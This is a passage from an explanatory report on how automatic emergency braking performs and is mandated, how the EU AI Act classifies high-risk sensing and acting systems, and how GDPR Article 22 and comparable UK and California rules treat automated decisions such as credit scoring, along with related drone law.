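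The gap was wider in newer cars. Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, studied 2.4 million vehicles that had been in crashes. They estimated that a warning alone prevented 16% of front-to-rear crashes, while a warning with braking prevented 49%.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives the newest of these estimates for braking. PARTS, which also ran the study by Aukema and colleagues, is a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The 2025 study linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic braking had 49.1% fewer front-to-rear crashes, 55.3% fewer with moderate or worse injuries, and 41.8% fewer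 with serious or fatal injuries. The reduction in all front-to-rear crashes rose from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. PARTS did not estimate the effect of a warning alone, because few newer cars have a warning without braking.

Automatic braking has done much less for pedestrians. PARTS found that braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by 8.5%. Adding steering to a warning also reduced crashes, but by less than adding braking did. Lane departure warnings alone had no significant effect on single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, while cars that also steered back into the lane had 5.3% fewer of these crashes.

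These studies share some weaknesses. The PARTS data included whether a car left the factory with a feature, but not whether the driver had switched it off or how far the car had travelled. In place of distance, the researchers counted how often other drivers hit each group of cars from behind, assuming that a car's own front sensors do not affect this.

Cicchino gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since cars with both warning and braking were rear-ended 20% more often. If the same increase applied to the cars Aukema and colleagues studied, their 49% reduction would be about 39%. A later check suggests the error is much smaller. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, research using actual mileage found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the usual method.

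Heavy trucks are a partial exception to the advantage of automatic braking over warnings. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems*, a study of heavy trucks on American highways from 2017 to 2019, found both effective. A researcher told Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, that each prevented around 40% of rear-end crashes. He still favoured braking because he expected it to make the remaining crashes less severe. But fleets can add some warning systems to trucks they already own, so a law that required automatic braking might delay a benefit that warnings could bring.

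### Braking when nothing is there

A false warning may startle or annoy a driver, but false braking can slow a car sharply on a clear road, and the driver behind may not stop in time. Carrier Management (2024) reported in April that NHTSA had upgraded an investigation into unexpected braking in about three million Hondas, after 2,876 consumer complaints. NHTSA listed 93 injury incidents and 47 crashes that might be related. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* describes a second investigation, which covers an estimated 295,125 other Hondas, with reports of three crashes and eight injuries.

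These reports do not give a rate of false braking, because some drivers may have mistaken a correct intervention for a false one and others will not have complained. The studies of crash reductions do not show how often false braking happens either. They mainly count crashes in which the equipped car hits the one in front, while false braking causes crashes in which the car behind hits the equipped car.

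Cicchino's figures allow a rough estimate of the net effect. If a group of cars without warning or braking ran into other cars 100 times and were run into 100 times, adding both features would change these numbers to 50 and 120, reducing the total from 200 to 170. The total falls even if the whole 20% increase is attributed to braking, including correct braking that surprises the driver behind. That increase should shrink as more of the following cars have automatic braking.

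Automatic emergency braking can help some people and harm others. A driver whose car brakes for no reason and is hit by another car might never have needed the system. The benefit to everyone else is a good reason to allow the technology, but it does not excuse a manufacturer from fixing the fault that causes false braking.

### Laws that require a machine to act

If automatic action prevents more harm than it causes, lawmakers can make it compulsory. The EU has required automatic emergency braking in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Australia has required it in all new cars since March 2025, according to CarExpert's *Yes, this safety tech has really reduced car crashes*. Nobody has to wear an insulin pump, so the closest equivalent in medicine is a public duty to offer one. In 2023 England's health technology body recommended closed-loop systems for many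 people with type 1 diabetes, which committed the National Health Service to funding them over a five-year rollout.

In 2021, the US Congress ordered a rule requiring new cars to warn the driver of an imminent collision and then brake if the driver did not. NHTSA issued the rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in May 2024. It covers new passenger cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). They must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also engage at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

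The standard restricts braking as well as requiring it. In one test, a car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in another, it drives between two parked cars. The system must not brake hard in either test, so a manufacturer cannot pass by making it brake at the slightest sign of an obstacle.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main trade group, objected that the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA granted parts of the industry's petitions that November but left most of the rule unchanged. The trade group went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February while the government reviews the rule.

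On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a new rule, although the headline of its press release, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. NHTSA said 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. It also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

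Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called NHTSA's extension of the deadline for automatic emergency braking "an unnecessary delay" in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). The group finds the delay especially odd because the government is also speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

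Most American buyers will get some form of automatic braking whatever happens to the deadline. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to at least 95% of their light vehicles. The promise sets a low bar, since a system can qualify by slowing the car by just 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph.

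The federal dispute is therefore mostly about how well cars must brake. At 90 mph a car has to start braking much further from an obstacle, when its sensors have less evidence that the obstacle is real. Better sensors can reduce both missed obstacles and false stops, but with the same sensors, a system set to brake earlier will usually make more false stops. If the new data show that false stops are common at high speed, NHTSA could lower the maximum speed at which automatic braking is required and keep the mandate for the slower crashes that current systems already prevent.

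## How does the EU AI Act decide which sensing and acting systems are high-risk?

The AI Act uses the same definition of an AI system for systems that act and systems that only inform. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system, designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions, content or other outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Software that blocks a bank card, for example, changes a virtual environment. The definition covers both a collision warning, which is a prediction, and an automatic brake, which acts on one, as long as both use AI.

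A system has to infer something to count as an AI system under the Act. A spring gun and a factory gate wired to a light beam both act without a person, but neither is an AI system because each has one fixed response to one signal.

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. It can be part of a product that EU safety laws already regulate, or it can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as scoring people for credit.

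The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the fullest account of how to apply Article 6. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines were still a draft in early December, so the examples below could change. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

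### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. Annex I includes laws on machinery, toys, lifts, gas appliances, radio equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft.

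A component is a safety component if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it has a safety function, meaning that its provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The second is that its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. The main evidence of a safety function is the instructions, technical documents and advertising. Evidence of dangerous failure comes from the system's design and an analysis of how it could fail.

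The European Commission interprets failure broadly to include missed detections, false alarms, late outputs and a gradual loss of accuracy, though the danger must be more than theoretical. The harm covered includes physical injury, illness, property damage and psychological trauma that makes ordinary tasks much harder, but not inconvenience, reputational damage or purely financial loss.

The Commission's examples show how the two tests work.

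| AI system | Provider's purpose | Safety component? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision system that stops or slows a robot when someone enters its work area | Preventing injury | Yes, because of its purpose |
| Lane assistance in a car | A better driving experience | Yes, because it could steer into a collision |
| Software that chooses where to spray chemicals on farmland | Using chemicals efficiently | Yes, if it could fail to account for people nearby |
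| Software in a farm drone that forecasts crop yield | Planning | No |
| Software that adjusts combustion in a gas appliance | Saving energy | Yes, if a fault could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion |
| Smart thermostat that learns a household's routine | Comfort and saving energy | No, if a fault would only make the home uncomfortable or raise bills |

The two farm systems might use the same camera. A wrong yield forecast may lose the farmer money, but an error in the spraying software may poison someone. The ability to spray matters because it makes an error dangerous. Acting is not enough by itself, since the Commission also leaves out software that optimises irrigation, which may control how much water a field gets. The thermostat also acts when it switches the heating on and off.

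Nor is acting necessary. Software that only detects worn parts can have a safety function if someone could be hurt when nobody replaces them.

### The July 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council amended these tests in July 2026 because they thought the old definition was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Automating a task therefore does not by itself make software a safety component.

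Under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component despite the exclusion in Article 6(1a). A carmaker therefore cannot take lane assistance out of the definition by marketing it as a convenience. Since the original Act already covered dangerous failure, the amendments probably change little for systems that can injure people. They mainly reassure providers whose software runs inside a regulated product but does not affect the product's safety.

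The general definition in Article 3(14) covers danger to the "health and safety of persons or property" under both tests, while Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety", not property. Suppose software makes a goods lift run faster, and a fault could wreck the cargo but not hurt anyone. The provider could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes the software as performance optimisation and that Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion. An authority could reply that software able to wreck cargo is not "non-safety related", or that Article 6(1b) only shortens the phrase in the general definition. The recital explaining the amendment refers to both people and property, which supports the authority's position.

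### The need for an outside check

A safety component is high-risk only if its product must also undergo third-party assessment, so the table covers only one of the two conditions. Gas boilers meet the assessment condition because EU law requires an independent body to examine them before sale. The warehouse patrol robot described earlier usually does not, although bad navigation software could drive it into a worker.

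In the Commission's view, a product still meets the condition if its manufacturer can avoid the independent body only by following harmonised standards, because the law subjects the product to extra scrutiny. Otherwise manufacturers could choose their risk category by choosing an assessment procedure. An AI person detector with fixed behaviour would therefore be high-risk even if its manufacturer followed the standards and assessed it without the independent body, though its detailed AI duties will come through the Machinery Regulation. The July amendments confirm that high-risk status does not remove a manufacturer's option to use standards.

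Under another new provision, Article 6(1c), third-party assessments do not count towards high-risk classification if a law requires them solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. This affects a camera that locks a door. The European Commission accepts that AI in a smart lock may be a safety component, depending on the lock's design and especially where children or vulnerable people may use it. However, the Radio Equipment Directive lets manufacturers assess their products' safety themselves. If no stricter product law applies, the lock would probably not be high-risk under Article 6(1), even if a fault could trap someone inside.

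### Scoring and identifying people

Under Article 6(2), a system can be high-risk solely because its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, even if it can only produce information and cannot injure anyone. Annex III groups these uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Software for schools or employers is high-risk under this rule only if it matches one of the specific uses listed in its area.

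Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses even when a bank employee decides on the loan, because a low score can lead the employee to refuse it. Ranking job applicants and marking exams are listed for similar reasons. Software that assesses only companies' credit is not high-risk, even though a bad score could ruin a company, because the list covers only the credit scoring of individuals.

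A face recognition system that only identifies people can be high-risk, while one that controls a door is not. The European Commission gives the example of cameras in the walls or ceiling of a stadium. If software compares the recorded faces with a database to identify offenders after an incident, the system is high-risk. A face scanner that controls entry to a power plant is not high-risk.

The Act's drafters considered remote identification a greater threat to rights because the cameras can identify a whole crowd without anyone taking part, whereas people step up to the scanner knowingly. They also thought remote identification could discourage people from attending gatherings such as protests. Police use of live face recognition has separate restrictions.

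This reasoning works well for staff who have registered to use a door. It is less convincing for another of the Commission's examples, a stadium entrance that compares visitors' faces with a list of banned people. The Commission treats this system as outside the listed use because visitors must step in front of the camera to get in. But a wrong match can keep out an innocent supporter, and stepping in front of the camera does not make that mistake less harmful.

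Cameras that read the mood of a concert crowd, so that the organisers can send guards where people seem aggressive, are high-risk because they are emotion recognition systems. A system that detects a driver falling asleep, takes control and stops the car is not an emotion recognition system, because tiredness is a physical state. It could still be high-risk as a safety component of the car.

### Sensors in critical infrastructure

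The listed use for critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In the Commission's view, it applies only to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical.

In several examples from this area, the classification depends on whether the system can act. Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk, while a platform that only analyses the traffic is not. A robot that patrols a heating plant is not high-risk because it can detect problems but cannot intervene. Software that warns a control centre about a coming power cut is also not high-risk, because it leaves the operator to respond.

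Other examples, however, classify sensing systems as high-risk, including an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that recognises objects too heavy for a vulnerable bridge. Software that finds anomalies in electricity grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check. Software fits both descriptions if the operator checks the anomaly it flags and then decides whether to shut down part of the grid.

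It would be better to separate these cases by what would happen if the system missed something. The European Commission tells providers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and it describes the power-cut warning as one precaution among several. If nothing else would detect an overloaded bridge, a missed detection could kill people even though the system cannot close the road. Similarly, if the plant's staff relied on the patrol robot to find gas leaks, its inability to close a valve would be a poor reason to exclude it from the high-risk category, just as a glucose sensor can injure a wearer who trusts its readings.

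### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some software does only a minor job within a listed use, such as filing applications that university staff will later assess. Article 6(3) exempts a system of this kind if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. According to the Commission, the provider does not have to carry out a separate assessment of the risk. It has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

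- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as unusual marks from one teacher, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
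- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software that files the documents in a visa application can be exempt, but not if it also labels them "useful" or "less useful", because the labels may affect what the official considers. Software that recommends an outcome does more than prepare for the decision, even if the official is free to ignore the recommendation. A provider also cannot divide a system into small modules and exempt each one. If the modules together influence decisions about individuals in a listed use, the whole system is high-risk. The Commission applies the same principle to linked AI agents.

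A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work, finances, health or behaviour. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for recruitment decisions that depart from a company's usual pattern might otherwise qualify, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Credit-scoring software evaluates an applicant's finances, so it cannot use the exemption either.

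The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply to AI that is high-risk under the product route, so software that could make a gas boiler explode is not exempt just because its task is narrow.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must record its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. The July amendments kept the duty to register but reduced the information required. Authorities can ask for the provider's assessment, evaluate the system themselves and order changes. They can also penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

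### The resulting rule and its dates

An AI system is high-risk if it fits either of these descriptions:

1. From 2 August 2028: it is a product covered by a law in Annex I, or its provider intends it to be used as a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product at least partly for reasons of health and safety. A safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them, subject to Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b).
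2. From 2 December 2027: its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, unless it does no profiling and meets at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3).

Neither description requires the system to act or to work without human involvement. The power to act matters when it makes a failure dangerous, while human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor enough for the exemption.

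Lawmakers originally set the dates at 2 August 2027 for products and 2 August 2026 for listed uses. They postponed both largely because companies did not yet have the standards they needed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By that update, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The classification guidelines also missed their deadline of 2 February 2026, which helped speed the postponement through, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

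A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the Act's cut-off date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This avoids forcing companies to redesign products already on sale, but it also gives them a reason to release new ones before the deadline.

### Judging by risk and relying on providers

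The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives the main argument for judging AI systems by risk, which is that most pose little or no risk, so lawmakers can concentrate on the few that could do serious harm. The Commission adds that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. A rejected job applicant may therefore be unable to tell whether the software was unfair, which is a reason to regulate software that scores applicants even when a person makes the final decision. For products, the Commission wants to build on the risk classes in existing safety laws and spare makers of low-risk devices unnecessary work.

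A high-risk category based on the ability to act would serve these aims badly, because it would include a thermostat that can switch on the heating but exclude software that only calculates a credit score.

The main criticism is that the tests depend too much on what providers declare. The law firm Freshfields describes Article 6(3) as letting providers "self-declare" that their systems are not high-risk. Providers also define a system's intended purpose, which determines whether it has a listed use and whether a component has a safety function. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has an incentive to describe it as a tool for sorting documents.

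According to the European Commission, a system's intended purpose depends on all of the provider's material, including advertisements and examples. A clause in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses therefore has no effect if the advertising promotes them. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything, the tool's intended purpose can include high-risk uses that are feasible and foreseeable.

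The problem is harder when a provider consistently describes a narrow purpose but can predict that some customers will ignore it. The Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, so a system does not become high-risk just because misuse is likely. A customer who changes the purpose to a high-risk one can become subject to the provider's duties, but may not realise this or may lack the technical knowledge to meet them.

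The failure test makes the criticism less serious for products. A carmaker can choose how to describe lane assistance, but the description doesn't change what happens when the software steers into another car. The carmaker usually does the first analysis of possible failures, and an authority can check it by testing the car.

Annex III has no equivalent for most of its uses. If a provider doesn't intend its software for hiring, the software does not become high-risk merely because an error could lead to someone losing a job. Providers can also claim an Article 6(3) exemption without outside approval before sale, so an authority may discover a false claim only after the system has affected many people. Lawmakers could require independent checks of a sample of registered exemptions, which would cost less than checking every system and make false claims riskier for providers.

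## When does data protection law treat a sensor's output as a decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything an organisation does with information about identifiable people, including collecting it. A shop camera that records customers' faces is therefore regulated from its first day, even if it controls nothing and nobody watches the recordings. Article 22 sets a second threshold, which is met when automated processing leads to a decision that seriously affects someone, whether or not the system can act physically.

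Even a private householder can cross the first threshold. After several attacks on his family's home in the Czech Republic, František Ryneš put up a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The camera only stored the pictures on a hard disk. When someone later broke a window, the recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom objected to the filming. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the exemption for purely household activities did not cover a camera that filmed a public space, though Ryneš could still argue that protecting his family and property justified the filming. The Court was applying an older directive, but the GDPR has the same exemption.

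### Duties that begin with collection

Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A controller needs one of six lawful bases, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation. Shops with security cameras usually rely on another of the six, their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the rights of the people they film. Consent rarely works for a camera, because a passer-by can refuse only by avoiding the area.

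The controller must also collect data for specific purposes and not reuse it in ways that conflict with them. A shop that films its tills to deter theft cannot simply use the recordings to rank its cashiers by speed. The controller must collect no more data than it needs, keep it no longer than necessary and tell people what it is doing. In December 2025 the CJEU held that a Stockholm transport company had to inform passengers when its ticket inspectors filmed them with body cameras, even though the passengers had not handed over any data themselves.

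Stricter rules apply to biometric data, which includes the measurements that software extracts to recognise a face but not an ordinary photograph of one. The GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The Commission would leave stadium entrances that scan for banned visitors out of the AI Act's high-risk category for remote identification, but under the GDPR the stadium needs an exception before it scans anyone. In 2019, Denmark's data protection authority allowed the football club Brøndby to run such a system. In 2021, Spain's authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning everyone who entered certain shops to find a few people whom courts had banned. The system discarded the other customers' data almost at once, but only after it had processed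 the faces of children and other people with no connection to any offence.

The controller must write a data protection impact assessment before some kinds of processing, including any large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public. The assessment describes the system, the risks to people and the measures that will reduce those risks. If the risk is still high after these measures, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. National authorities publish lists of other activities that need an assessment, and a draft law from the Council of the EU would replace these with one European list.

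Police forces follow separate data rules when they investigate crime, but for everyone else these duties apply whether or not a system can act. Connecting a lawful camera to a lock may still require its owner to justify a new purpose and assess new risks.

### The three parts of Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the CJEU split this into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and its effects must be serious enough. The court also settled an old argument about the word "right" by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company breaks it even if nobody complains.

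There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records or biometric data used for identification.

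According to guidelines that EU regulators revised in 2018, a fine based purely on a speed camera's evidence is an automated decision, even if it involves no profiling. The camera's reading would only be evidence if an official reviewed the case and decided whether to issue the fine.

The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so the system still falls under Article 22 if a clerk signs every fine without reviewing it.

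The third condition excludes many automatic actions. A car park barrier that opens when a camera reads a number plate is a closed loop, but if it stays shut and the driver waits two minutes for an attendant, the effect on the driver is not significant. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement as examples of significant effects. If a warehouse used camera data to dismiss slow workers automatically, the dismissals would clearly qualify.

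### How a score became a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and remove entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

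SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a credit score and that the lender made the decision. A German court doubted this and asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score counts as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. "Decision" is a broad word in the GDPR and can include the result of a calculation. The score was calculated automatically, and it significantly affected applicants because, according to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

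The judges were also worried that the two companies could avoid Article 22 altogether by splitting the work between them. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its formula, and the bank could not because it did not know the formula.

This is a good reason for the result, but it fits the wording of Article 22 less easily. Refusing credit was clearly the kind of decision Article 22 covers, and SCHUFA's scores were clearly automatic, but it was less clear that a score is a decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved and did not examine the lending market itself. Another national court might find that banks in its country give scores less weight.

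SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends partly on what its customers do. Suppose one bank rejects everyone below a certain score, while another interviews each applicant and often lends to people with low scores. The same score could be a decision when it goes to the first bank and only information when it goes to the second. The AI Act avoids this uncertainty by relying on the provider's stated purpose. A scoring company can reduce the uncertainty by asking its customers how they use the scores.

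The same reasoning could apply to sensors. A security company might keep its own list of suspected shoplifters and alert a shop when a camera recognises one of them. If the guards turn away nearly everyone the system flags, the alert plays much the same role as SCHUFA's score. Losing access to one shop may be too minor to count, but a person whom the alerts keep out of every supermarket in town has a stronger case. If the security company only ran the software on the shop's instructions, the shop would be the controller and would be responsible for the whole process.

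The ruling still allowed credit scores, but SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The German court had to decide whether national law provided one, and it had serious doubts because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

### What the person can find out

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. But the scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet, later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

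The CJEU held that the company must explain to her the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding year, but the CJEU found that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise or intelligible enough.

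A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. National law cannot deny access in advance whenever a business secret is involved, as an Austrian provision generally did.

These explanations suit credit scores better than images. A loan applicant can understand that another €200 of monthly income would have changed the result, but telling someone which pixels led a camera to identify them as a thief would be useless. A better explanation would name the photograph that the system compared with their face, the similarity it found and the level needed for an alert. The person could then reply that the photograph shows somebody else.

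The case does not settle how serious an effect has to be. The CJEU treated the refusal as an Article 22 decision without discussing whether losing a €10 phone contract was significant enough, which suggests the threshold may be fairly low.

### The thresholds in Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When an organisation assesses whether human involvement is meaningful, it must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. As in the EU, the rules apply only if the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect.

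The bigger change is that British organisations can now generally make decisions above the threshold if they inform people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The older kind of prohibition still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used for identification. A lender can therefore automate a refusal based on income more freely than an employer can automate a dismissal based on face recognition.

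California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 covering technology that uses personal information and computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". Human review takes a system outside this definition only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, examines the output and other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

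| Law | Threshold for automation | Decisions covered | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU GDPR | "Based solely on automated processing" | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Forbidden unless an exception applies |
| UK Act | "No meaningful human involvement" | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Usually allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data |
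| California rules | "Replace" or "substantially replace" human decisions | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare | Allowed with notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |

California's list is easier to apply than a general test of significance, but it doesn't cover a shop that automatically bars a customer, however much the ban matters to that person. The rules also apply only to businesses that are above a certain size or hold large amounts of personal data.

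The three laws could also treat SCHUFA's business differently. In the EU, the company that produces a score may be making the decision. The British and Californian definitions focus on the lender and what its staff do with the score. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

California regulates some sensing before any decision follows. A business must assess the risks if, for example, it systematically observes its workers or job applicants and uses automated processing to infer their abilities, performance or behaviour. This requirement resembles the GDPR's impact assessment but covers a narrower range of monitoring.

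### The proposed new Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The new text would have set out when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting with a person's right not to face them. It would also have made the contract exception easier to use. A lender, for example, could have relied on it "regardless of whether" a person could make the decision instead.

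The three exceptions would have stayed. The Commission presented the change as a matter of legal certainty, while the law firm Steptoe said it would significantly alter the EU's approach to automated decisions. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that it would remove a prohibition that had limited exceptions. The wording matters because courts usually read exceptions to a right narrowly, and a company could argue that a list of permitted decisions should be read more broadly.

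The change to the contract exception would probably have more practical effect. Bank staff can nearly always assess a loan by hand, only more slowly, so under a strict reading of "necessary" a bank can rarely show that it needs automation. If the possibility of manual assessment no longer ruled out the exception, most online lenders could use it, and customers would depend on the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

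Member states have resisted the first change more than the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that seemed to preserve the structure of Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, again begins with the person's right not to be subject to an automated decision. But an introductory recital still says that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive.

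The May draft would also relax the biometric rules for some doors and devices. It distinguishes identification, which searches a database to find out who someone is, from verification, which checks whether people are who they claim to be. The draft would allow verification with biometric data if the person has sole control of the data or of the means of checking it. An office lock that compares an employee's face with a template stored only on the employee's phone might qualify. The exception would not cover a camera that searches the company's database for a visitor's face, because that is identification.

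EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position still includes safeguards for biometric verification. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had not adopted a position by late October and faced more than 1,000 proposed amendments. Negotiations on a final text can start only after Parliament adopts its position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

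Some supporters of reform doubt that new wording will achieve much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that, unless enforcement changes, the authorities that read the GDPR broadly will read any new exemptions narrowly.

### Agents that collect data as they work

An AI agent, which pursues a goal through a series of actions, can collect personal data that nobody planned for. For example, an agent asked to arrange a meeting might search a mailbox and read a colleague's message about cancer treatment. The agent has then processed health data, even if it was only looking for a meeting time.

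In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's data protection regulator warned that organisations might define an agent's purposes too broadly and let it process more information than its task requires. It also expected agents to increase the number of automated decisions and to use or infer sensitive data unintentionally. The organisation that deploys the agent remains responsible for following data protection law. Giving an agent access to a whole mailbox in case it needs something there would be hard to reconcile with the duty to collect only what is necessary.

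The Council's May draft contains a conditional exemption for sensitive data that turns up incidentally while a company develops or operates an AI system. A recital excludes sensitive data collected through prompts when people use the system. If the message about cancer treatment reaches the model as part of a prompt, the exemption would probably not help the agent's operator.

### A camera that puts a drone in a new category

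Under EU drone law, adding a sensor to a machine that already moves can create a new legal duty. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/947 requires people who fly drones in the lowest-risk category to register as operators if the drone weighs at least 250 grams at take-off or could hit someone with more than 80 joules of energy. If the drone is below both limits, they must still register if it has a sensor "able to capture personal data", unless the drone counts as a toy under EU safety law.

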